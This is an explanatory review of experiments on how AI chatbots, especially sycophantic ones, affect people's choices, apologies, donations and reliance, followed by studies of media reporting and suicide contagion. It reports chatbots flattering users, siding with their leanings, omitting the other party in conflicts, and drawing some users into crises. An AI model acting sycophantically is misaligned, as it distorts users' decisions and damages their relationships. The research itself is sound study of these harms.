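For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them for real money, in March 2026. In one, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but might get lost on the way. Others involved investing, saving or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a substantial amount. Software then randomly assigned each decision to no chat, a chat with a chatbot that imitated consumer products like ChatGPT, or a chat with a more sycophantic chatbot. The chats lasted about three minutes, and the suggested opening message included which way the participant was leaning.

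The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the participant's side. Yet people who used it made choices less in line with their leaning than people who had no chat. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher number and those who leaned towards a lower one ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Those leaning high chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and those leaning low chose 0.10 higher. The no-chat group had also stated a leaning, so people drifting back from a first impression alone does not explain the narrowing.

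Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering chatbot tells people things they had overlooked, which tend to count against what they were about to do. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chat made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. But people who chatted spent about three more minutes on the problem, and thinking for longer might itself moderate people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this explanation because the narrowing was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer, and because the content of the chats predicted their effects. The second reason shows that content matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the extra time. A better test would have included a group that spent three minutes reading neutral information about the task.

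The second chatbot had the same instructions plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the gap between people with opposite leanings narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The added instruction left these people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did. This is good evidence that sycophancy affects decisions, although in these tasks it only cancelled the chat's moderating effect. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect best and flattery predicted it least, so one-sided content may matter more than praise. However, the instruction changed the chatbot's arguments, agreement and compliments all at once, and the researchers did not randomise these features separately.

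Flattery also affects how people see their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower, a difference of about 10%. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies reduced willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other.

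These figures compare one AI with another, as none of the three experiments included people who got no advice. *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, in Scientific American, reports that for the imagined conflicts, the researchers had told the comparison AI to be critical of the user but polite. In the live chats, the 10% difference of 0.49 points implies that willingness to apologise averaged roughly 4.9 after the non-sycophantic AI and 4.4 after the sycophantic one. Both AIs made people more willing to apologise if people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 4.2, but less willing if they would have averaged 5.2.

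Cheng and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with those of Conlon and Schwardmann. Both teams found that more sycophancy moves people towards their own side, but only Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chat with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or pride is at stake, and a quarrel fits that description better than a savings decision does. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. If people benefit from a chat because they hear what they had overlooked, they lose much of that benefit when the chatbot leaves out the other person.

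### What 249 researchers expected

Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the result. About 85% correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people's choices further apart. Economists and computer scientists made this second prediction at similar rates, as did senior and junior researchers. Only 10% predicted that choices would move closer together by at least as much as they did.

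Most of those who did predict a narrowing expected it because they thought flattery would backfire. They therefore expected more flattery to narrow the gap further, but it removed the effect. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would push them apart.

The researchers correctly predicted what the chatbot would write but not how it would affect people. Anyone who concludes from a flattering transcript that the flattery drove the user's decision is making the same inference, from what the chatbot wrote to how it affected someone. Agreement between experts offers little reassurance, because hundreds of people can share one plausible assumption.

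A large majority of the survey's respondents got the direction of the effect wrong in an experiment whose design they knew, so expert intuition about what a chatbot did to somebody is weak evidence unless experiments on similar decisions support it. But the survey doesn't show that expert judgement is worthless. The respondents volunteered through mailing lists, and they were predicting an average across 30 tasks, not studying one person's history and messages. They were also told to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic, which may have made them focus on the flattery rather than the information. They might have made better predictions about quarrels.

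### Convincing advice and unchanged donations

People can also be impressed by an AI's advice without it detectably changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered 423 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI's instructions described the decision and told it to stay on topic, but did not tell it to encourage giving.

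| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Participants still rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations, and rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave facts and reasons more often.

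A non-significant difference doesn't rule out an effect. Maier and colleagues' test statistic implies that the £4.6 difference between AI advice and no advice has a standard error of about £2.9. The data are therefore compatible with AI advice lowering the average donation by as much as £10.3 or raising it by as much as £1.1. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about £8, which is more than a quarter of what people gave without advice. Its chance of detecting a £4 difference is less than one in three.

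In the donation experiment with professional canvassers, a chatbot told to raise money increased gifts by about 21p in the pound, which would be about £20 of a £97 prize. Maier and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, so their result suggests that ordinary advice moves donations much less than a deliberate appeal does, at least when the money would come from a prize that people have only a chance of winning.

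The AI's recommendations help to explain why. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But in conversations where it named an amount, it suggested £36.7 on average, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the AI was accommodating the views of the people it talked to. Even if every participant had donated £36.7, the average would have been only about £6 higher than without advice, a difference the study could easily have missed. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignored the AI.

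### Following advice and being changed by it

Surveys often ask people whether they followed a chatbot's advice, and most say yes. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because the chatbot had given them suggestions too.

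Neither percentage shows how many people acted differently because of the advice. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people to exercise more, and 75 of them do. If 65 of those would have done so anyway, the advice changed what 10 people did. All 75 can truthfully report that they followed the advice, because following it only requires that their actions match it. The 16-point difference between the groups doesn't show how many people the advice influenced either, because the groups received different advice. People may find a suggestion about sleep easier to follow than one about watercolours, or may be more likely to have been planning it already.

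A chatbot could even get people to follow its advice more often by influencing them less. If it worked out what each user already intended to do and recommended that, nearly everyone would follow its advice and nobody would change their plans. This makes one of Luettgau and colleagues' firmer findings harder to interpret. They randomly gave some versions of the chatbot personal information about the user, which raised the reported rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The information may have helped the chatbot change more decisions, or only predict better what people were already going to do. Participants were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which is some evidence that the chatbot changed decisions, because people are less likely to have planned something that surprises them. But the researchers did not randomise how surprising the advice was.

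A more direct test would randomise the recommendation. For example, a chatbot could advise half of the participants to raise a problem with their manager now and the other half to wait a month, and researchers could count how many people in each group raised it within the month. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other did so, the choice of recommendation changed that share by 10 percentage points, regardless of how many people said they followed it. Researchers can also randomise the reasons given for a recommendation. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. This suggests that people don't just do whatever a chatbot recommends.

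Feeling persuaded has a similar weakness, since people can only guess what they would have decided without the chat. They may also find advice convincing just because it agrees with them. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the more an adviser seemed to side with participants, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was. The correlation was about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers.

A chat can also make people surer of a choice without improving it. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, both chatbots made participants more certain that they had chosen well. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did, although it seemed to reduce errors less. Someone who feels surer after a conversation may therefore be making the same decision they would have made without it.

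Ratings of a conversation also depend on who gives them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner. People rated the AI's support as clearly better than the human's only if they had preferred the AI. In an automated analysis, the AI's messages were equally empathetic whether or not the person had preferred it, so the difference seems to have come from the participants.

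People who give a chatbot low ratings may still have been influenced by it. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people talk to one of eight chatbots with different personalities about giving to charity. Participants thought the pessimistic chatbots were less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them, though the personalities had no significant overall effect on donations. People can also fail to notice an influence, as most of the book buyers in the shopping experiment did. Because people can either overstate or understate a chatbot's influence, nobody can correct self-reports by assuming that the error is always in the same direction.

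### Well-being after the advice

Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being, with standard questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and related matters. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies. After two to three weeks there was no detectable difference. The study had no group without a chat, so it cannot show whether either kind of chat was better than none.

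People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who had not. This is not good evidence that the advice worked, because the same pattern appeared, if anything more strongly, among the people who had chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have answered both questions the way they thought the researchers wanted.

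The comparison group matters just as much for apparent harm. In each condition, about 6% to 8% of participants worsened enough to cross the clinical threshold on a short questionnaire for depression or anxiety. If the study had included only advice-seekers, each of these cases would have looked like possible harm from the chatbot. But the rate was about the same among people who had talked about hobbies, so the study gives no sign that personal advice caused the deterioration. The advice may still have harmed a few people and helped a similar number, since those effects would cancel out in the totals.

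### A month of daily conversations

Regular chatting may matter more than a single chat. Shi and colleagues, working with ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

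| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone used the same product for a month, so the differences between the groups reflect what they talked about and not just getting used to a chatbot. Willingness to choose an AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 points in the impersonal group, a difference of about 13 points.

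Before the conversations began, the personal group was already 11 points above the impersonal group, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups of over 300. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers and still found a clear effect. If the starting gap were due to chance, it would also tend to shrink by the second survey, but it grew.

The trial is good evidence that personal conversations with an AI make people more willing to have more of them. If people act on this preference, one conversation leads to others, each of which might influence a decision. But Shi and colleagues measured only what participants said they would choose, and did not track whether anyone confided less in friends.

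In their shorter experiments, people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Most of this difference seems to have come from people warming to the stranger. The share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% in the stranger group, but barely changed in the AI group, where it had been about 68% before the chat. A comparison group that talked to nobody would have made this easier to check.

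### Why some experiments find effects and others do not

The experiments differ in their comparison groups and in what they count as an outcome.

| Experiment | What it compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chat and no chat | Choices, mostly for real money | Gap between opposite leanings narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations |
| Maier and colleagues | AI advice and no advice | Donation from a possible prize | £4.6 less, not significant |
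| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Sycophantic AI and non-sycophantic AI | Stated willingness to make amends | 0.49 points lower out of 7 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice and a chat about hobbies | Reported advice-following | 16 points higher |
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Personal and impersonal topics | Stated preference for an AI | About 13 points higher |

A difference in measurement could explain why only one of the experiments in the first two rows found an effect, though both compared ordinary AI advice with none. Conlon and Schwardmann measured movement relative to each person's leaning, and found that people leaning high came down by about as much as people leaning low went up. If half of the participants leaned each way, the average choice would hardly have moved, and a researcher who compared only averages would have reported no effect.

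Maier and colleagues compared averages. AI advice might have made generous people give less and reluctant people give more, leaving the total almost unchanged. They can't rule this out because they asked only the AI group for an initial amount before the advice. Two people in that group cut their intended donations by £96 and £73, but without initial amounts from the control group, nobody can tell how often people make such changes on their own.

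Conlon and Schwardmann also collected far more data, with about 5,000 decisions in each condition and every participant making some decisions with a chatbot and some without. Maier and colleagues had roughly 140 people in each group and one decision from each person, so they could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more. They would probably have missed an effect the size of the one Conlon and Schwardmann found.

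Experiments that compare two chatbots tend to find larger differences than those that compare one chatbot with none. If a critical chatbot moves people one way and a flattering chatbot moves them the other, the gap between them is the sum of both effects. This comparison can show whether flattery matters, but it overstates the flattering chatbot's effect on someone who would otherwise have consulted nobody.

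People also lose no money by saying that they would apologise or that they prefer talking to an AI, whereas promising £50 of a prize means giving up £50 if they win. This might explain why the donation experiment found so little. But most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also involved real money, and chats still changed them, so money cannot be the whole explanation.

All of these experiments avoided the situations that cause the most concern. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to recall relatively minor conflicts, to spare them distress. Luettgau and colleagues recruited from the general population, limited the advice to one session and used software to block potentially harmful replies. They found that more than 60% of participants reported following even high-stakes advice, but they had not randomised the stakes, which they say would be ethically very difficult.

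## Population studies of media reports and suicide

Researchers may not randomly expose people to something that could lead them to suicide, but they can compare news coverage of suicide, which reaches whole populations, with official records of the deaths that follow. They have done so for half a century, in the longest-running attempt to show that words can lead people to a grave and irreversible act.

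The sociologist David Phillips began this research in 1974 with a study of suicide stories in the *New York Times*, according to the literature review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* Across 34 cases from 1947 to 1968, he found that suicides in the United States increased after the stories appeared. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe whose young hero dies by suicide. People said at the time that the book had led young men to imitate the hero, and some countries banned it.

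### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Comparing the number of suicides before and after a story is a poor test of its effect, because suicide rates rise and fall for many other reasons. Most of the later studies use an interrupted time series. The researchers fit a model to suicide counts from the months before the story, project it forward to estimate how many suicides would have occurred without the story, and compare this estimate with the number that did occur. The projection estimates the unseen outcome Y(0) for a whole population, not for any one person.

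Suppose a country has 400 suicides in March. The number has been growing by 2 a month, and April usually adds another 10 because of the season, so the expected number for April is 412. A famous singer dies by suicide on 1 April, and the country has 460 suicides that month. That is 60 more than in March, but 48 more than expected, an excess of about 12%. Even with a perfect forecast, a monthly count of this size would often be 20 higher or lower by chance, and in about one month in 20 it would be off by more than 40.

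A common version of the model is:

log(rate) = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since + season

Here "after" is 0 before the story and 1 from then on. b is the existing trend, "season" accounts for the yearly cycle, and d is any change in that trend afterwards. The term of interest is c, the sudden change in the rate when the story appears. If c is 0.12, the rate jumped by about 13%.

The model can remove a trend or seasonal pattern only if it describes them correctly, and it cannot remove the effect of another event in the same month. Researchers therefore often check a control outcome that the story should not affect but that a recession or a change in record-keeping might. They can also check whether the increase appears among the people and in the form they would expect from the story.

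### The size of the increase

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) combined the results of this research in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, published in the BMJ, a medical journal. They found 31 usable studies of news and other non-fiction, and based their main results on the 20 with a moderate risk of bias. The other 11, including the one by Phillips, had a serious risk. No study had a low risk, mainly because other causes of a change in suicides are hard to exclude.

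| Reporting | Outcome | Studies | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | Suicides by that method | 11 | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Any report on suicide, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |

The studies of celebrities typically followed the population for four weeks. All 14 found more suicides than expected, with increases ranging from 5% to 134%. The 13% is therefore an average of different effects across different people, countries and kinds of coverage.

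The average may also be too high. The pattern of results suggested that some studies that found small or no effects were never published. Three of the 14 studies concerned the death of the actor Robin Williams, and keeping only the best of those three lowered the average to 10%. Studies of a single celebrity found an increase of 17%, while studies that covered several found 8%. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think this is because the people in the single-celebrity studies were more famous. Researchers may instead have chosen to study some of those deaths because suicides had visibly risen afterwards, in which case 8% is the better guide to the effect of a typical celebrity's death.

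Total suicides rose, which is evidence that the reports did not only change the method used by people who would have died anyway. A rise in one method alone would not have ruled this out. However, follow-up lasted no more than two months, so the pooled figures don't show how many of the extra deaths would otherwise have occurred later in the year.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl, on 31 March 2017. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, analysed monthly suicide rates in the United States from 2013 to 2017 with the kind of model described above. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate jumped by 29% in April 2017 (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%), to its highest level in the five years. They found no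 significant jump among people aged 18 to 29 or 30 to 64.

Homicide was the control outcome. In the 10 to 17 age group, the average monthly number of homicide deaths was 19% higher after the release than before, but the model's estimate of the sudden increase at release was only 1%, because homicides had already been rising for years. A raw comparison of the averages is therefore misleading. The 1% estimate is also evidence against a general disruption in April 2017 that raised violent deaths of every kind.

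Bridge and colleagues used a separate forecasting method to estimate that 195 more young people than expected died by suicide between April and December. Their confidence interval of 168 to 222 is too narrow. It matches the interval for a simple count of 195, but the 195 is the difference between about 1,350 recorded deaths and a forecast. Chance variation in the recorded deaths alone would widen the interval to roughly 120 to 270, and error in the forecast would widen it further.

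The researchers had predicted that girls would be affected most, since the main character is a girl, but the increase was 35% for boys and a non-significant 15% for girls. The rate was also already above the forecast in March, although the series did not come out until the last day of that month.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, addressed both points by removing the long-term trend, which he allowed to curve, and the correlation between neighbouring months from the same data. Boys' suicides still rose by 0.17 per 100,000 in April, but they had risen by nearly the same amount in March, and he found no further increase in the three months after the release. Romer concluded that something else had probably caused both rises. The suicide rate among young men aged 15 to 19 had gone up by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which he thought far too much for one television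 series to explain. Girls' suicides had a small, non-significant increase in April and no similar increase in March, which he found more suggestive of contagion than the boys' figures.

The original team replied in Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), *Formal Comment*. They pointed out that Romer had reproduced their April result, and that Netflix had shown trailers to young people throughout March. To allow for this, they had treated March as before the release, as after it, and as neither, with consistent results. They also noted that a boy in the series attempts suicide, which gave male viewers someone to identify with. They said their models already included trend and season, whereas Romer's left out season.

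Romer replied in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that a trailer was unlikely to have as large an effect as the series itself. Discussion on Twitter increased sharply only in April, and Google searches about suicide did not noticeably rise until 6 April. He added that the forecasting method behind the 195 deaths could project only a straight line, so it would count an accelerating trend as an effect of the series. This limitation matters a great deal for the total because 137 of the 195 deaths came after April.

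Romer had seen no seasonal cycle in the monthly figures, but he later found one in the weekly figures, with adolescent suicides rising every spring. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, the apparent increase in 2017 disappears once the analysis accounts for this cycle. Romer therefore came to agree with Bridge and colleagues that season was important, but drew the opposite conclusion. They had modelled the season with smooth curves, which can understate a sharp rise.

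Each side explained the pattern it had not predicted. If trailers can explain a rise before the release, and one male character can explain a rise among boys, few results would have counted against the claim that the series caused suicides. Romer suggested that the series had harmed some girls and helped others, which would explain almost any result for girls. Both sides also made too much of the difference between the sexes. The confidence intervals for boys (12% to 64%) and girls (−11% to 50%) overlap so much that the same effect in both would not be surprising.

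Other studies add only a little support. *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, 2019) also found an increase among young people and none in other age groups. Carne, in *Suicide increase linked to 13 Reasons Why*, reports that the increase was 13%, or 94 deaths, over three months. Bridge and colleagues cite the study as independent support, but both teams analysed American deaths from the same period, so any coincidental rise that spring would have misled both.

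Canadian data are a better check. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) combined the second American study with one from Canada, allowing separately for the month before the release, and found an increase of 18% (9% to 27%). They judged the risk of bias to be moderate in these two studies and serious in the other four studies of fiction and suicide deaths. Those four were all of older television dramas, and three found no increase. The evidence that youth suicides rose in the spring of 2017 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the series caused the rise.

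### After the death of Robin Williams

The American actor and comedian Robin Williams died by suicide on 11 August 2014, and media around the world covered his death heavily. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* estimates that the United States had 1,841 more suicides than expected between August and December. Suicides by the method he used accounted for the difference. Studies in Canada and Australia also found increases of about 10%.

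Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, looked for the same effect in another English-speaking population. They used figures going back to 2000 to forecast 1,949 suicides for the last five months of 2014. The actual number was 2,051, a difference that was not statistically significant. October was the only month above its predicted range, but the previous October had a similar peak.

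They suggest several possible reasons. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where his film *Mrs Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per person, compared with $0.84 in North America. Mental health services and charities may have given middle-aged men more support, and people in their forties were the only age group with fewer suicides than expected. More restrained reporting is another possible reason, though British journalists criticised their own press's coverage of the death.

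The difference between this study and others may also be smaller than it seems. The 102 extra deaths are an increase of 5%, compared with the 10% found elsewhere. For October, the model predicted between 355 and 435 deaths, a range of about 10% either side of the middle, so a real increase of 10% could easily have stayed within it. The study is good evidence against a very large effect in England and Wales, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none.

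### Stories that may protect

If a story about a death can lead to more suicides, a story about recovery might lead to fewer. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who plans to end his life until others talk him out of it.

*Is the narrative the message?* tests both effects with 6,367 articles published in the Toronto press between 2011 and 2014. The researchers counted an article as potentially harmful if it described a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide along with the method. Potentially protective articles mentioned something such as an alternative to suicide and described no suicidal behaviour. Suicides increased after potentially harmful articles and declined after potentially protective ones, and the changes followed the amount of coverage. The decline is hard to attribute to the articles themselves, because a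 prevention campaign could both generate hopeful articles and help people directly.

Protective stories are easier to study because scientists are permitted to assign them at random. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite several studies, including a randomised trial among people who had recently considered or attempted suicide, which suggest that stories of coping can reduce suicidal thoughts. These findings concern thoughts rather than deaths, but the randomised comparison does not depend on a forecast.

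The same story may help some people and harm others. Romer and others surveyed young people about the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. Some vulnerable viewers who watched the whole season were afterwards less suicidal than people who had not watched it, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway fared worse. Viewers decided whether to stop, so distress may have caused them to stop. Still, *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles on the series, also lists harms as well as benefits such as less stigma and more willingness to seek help. National death rates show only the net effect.

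### Guidelines for journalists

Many countries have guidelines advising journalists to leave out the method of a suicide, avoid simple explanations for it and tell readers where to find help. If harmful reporting causes suicides, better reporting should prevent some. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries to test this.

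After reporting guidelines appeared, articles were 56% more likely to give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, 33% more likely to omit the method and 16% more likely to avoid oversimplifying the reasons. Evidence of change on the guidelines' other recommendations was weak or absent.

Only three studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, measured suicides. Together, they found that the suicide rate was 3% lower after the guidelines, with a confidence interval from 16% lower to 11% higher. The largest fall followed the Austrian guidelines and was clearest in regions where the media had worked closely with the people who wrote them. But the Austrian study compares 17 years with the following 18, during which much else changed, and the later Canadian study includes the pandemic.

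These studies were unlikely to give a clear result even if the guidelines work. If a celebrity's death raises suicides by 13% for one month, it adds about 1% to the year's total. Guidelines that completely prevented the effect of three such deaths a year would lower the annual rate by about 3%, and these studies could not reliably detect a change that small. The unclear result therefore doesn't confirm that the guidelines save lives, but it is only weak evidence that they don't.

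### How strong the causal case is

Romer lists several signs, of varying strength, that researchers look for. One is a rise in suicides that coincides with the story, among people who resemble the person in it and, if possible, by the same method. Others are larger effects from heavier coverage and a fall in suicides when reporting improves.

The timing of coverage is persuasive evidence because readers do not choose it. The date of a celebrity's death is unrelated to the state of mind of the people who later read about it, so their distress cannot have produced the coverage. The March figures seriously weakened the case against *13 Reasons Why* for the same reason.

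Similarity between the celebrity and the people who died is weaker evidence than researchers sometimes suggest. Men accounted for 76% of the extra American suicides after Williams's death (1,398 of 1,841), but they account for about the same share of American suicides in general, judging by the deaths that Bridge and colleagues counted among people aged 10 to 64. The male majority therefore doesn't show that men identified with a male star. The largest excess by age was among people aged 30 to 44, although Williams was 63.

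A rise in suicides by the method reported in the news is harder to attribute to other causes than a general rise. A recession or a bad winter might increase suicides in general, but there is no reason to expect it to particularly increase suicides by the method in that month's news. Across 11 studies, suicides by the reported method rose by 30%, more than twice the increase in suicides overall.

The evidence on dose is mixed. Besides the Toronto results, Scotti Requena and colleagues cite an analysis of 14,638 Austrian articles in which high volumes of harmful reporting were associated with higher suicide rates. In the BMJ analysis, however, each additional article made no detectable difference. The five studies in that analysis counted every kind of article on suicide, so the effects of harmful and protective articles may have cancelled out. Changes after guidelines were introduced add little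 evidence, for the reasons already given.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues state that their data cannot test causation. For celebrity suicides, though, it is hard to think of another cause that would raise suicides after so many separate deaths, in so many countries, and especially suicides by the same method each time. That is a reasonable case for general causation, but only in populations. None of these studies has data on whether the people who died had seen the coverage, and turning the 13% into a probability that a report caused one particular death takes further assumptions.

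### How chatbots differ from the news

An interrupted time series compares outcomes before and after a known date, such as the publication of a news report. Chatbot use provides no such date, because millions of people started at different times. Every reader of a news report also sees the same words, while chatbot conversations are private, differ for each user and may continue for months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the safety of chatbots, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, seldom with a single tipping point. Streaming had already made exposure harder to date because, as Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues observe, viewers can watch a series whenever they like.

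The other signs are also weaker evidence for chatbots, because users help to write their conversations. When a death resembles one in the news, any influence must have run from the report to the reader. If a transcript mentions a plan that the user later carries out, the user may have brought the plan to the chatbot. The dose is also ambiguous, since a person may talk to a chatbot for longer because they are getting worse, whereas a newspaper's print run does not depend on how one reader feels.

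Researchers on media and suicide have to guess who saw a report, but a chatbot's operator often has records of who used it, when, and what each side wrote. With those records, researchers could compare users with non-users, so any effect would not be diluted across the whole population.

### Natural experiments with chatbots

A natural experiment uses an event outside people's control that changes their exposure, much as a coin flip would. Although users choose when to open a chatbot, they have no control over when the company changes it.

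| Dated change | Possible comparison | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Update to a model | The same users before and after | An update can change many features at once |
| Withdrawal of a model | Its users and the users of other models | Losing a familiar chatbot may itself upset people |
| Outage | The hours without service and the same hours in other weeks | Outages are short, and people can turn to a rival |
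| Age limit | People just under and just over the limit | Users can lie about their age, and the law may grant other freedoms at the same age |

An outage shows what people do without the chatbot for an afternoon, which provides little evidence about the effects of months of daily use. An update shows the effect of replacing one version with another, which could be substantial, as with the two versions of GPT-4o in the persuasion experiments. But if both versions raise a risk equally, the comparison will show no change.

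The reason for the change also matters. If a company withdraws a model after a run of alarming incidents, fewer incidents may follow simply because the run was partly bad luck. A gradual release allows the clearest comparison if the company gives the new version first to users chosen at random. Until the other users receive it, comparing the two groups is a true experiment.

Two studies compare results from before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though neither measures a grave decision. *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* reports on a counselling chatbot that researchers tested about two weeks before the release and again in May 2023, with identical software and new participants. They compared the length of people's replies, their satisfaction and how well the counselling worked. Keeping the software fixed was a sound precaution, but the design measures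 how ChatGPT changed what people expect from other chatbots, and much else could have changed in those six months.

*The ChatGPT Effect* covers 517 social media posts about AI and mental health over ten years. Of these, 382 came after ChatGPT's release, in less than a fifth of the period. This is an abrupt change in what people talked about, but it does not show that anyone acted differently.

The small number of suicides would make a chatbot's effect hard to detect in national data. Before *13 Reasons Why* was released, about 120 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month. Suppose that 30% of this age group used a certain chatbot and that an update raised the risk among them by 10%. The national figure would rise by 3%, or fewer than four deaths a month, while the monthly count often varies by 11 through chance alone. Even with a perfect forecast of the deaths expected without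 the update, researchers would need about six years of data after it for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and the company would probably have replaced the model long before then. For the same chance of detection in a single month, the national figure would have to rise by about 26%.

Researchers could detect smaller effects if they studied more common outcomes, such as calls to a crisis line. Scotti Requena and colleagues cite work finding that a song by the American rapper Logic, named after a crisis line's phone number, led to a substantial increase in calls. An increase in calls is ambiguous, however, because it can mean that more people are in distress or that more people in distress are seeking help. Linking a company's records to medical records would give a clearer outcome for each user but would require the company's cooperation and strict protection of very private conversations.

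## Case reports, surveys and chat logs

Most of the public evidence that a chatbot led someone to a grave decision comes from case reports, surveys and chat logs. A case report starts with an outcome, such as a death, followed by a search for earlier chatbot use. A survey records what people remember of their conversations, and a chat log records what the user and the chatbot wrote. None of these includes a comparison group to show what would have happened without the chatbot.

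### Cases in the news

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for reports of psychiatric crises linked in time to chatbot use. They found 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. They did not check the articles against medical or court records, because they were studying how the press describes such cases.

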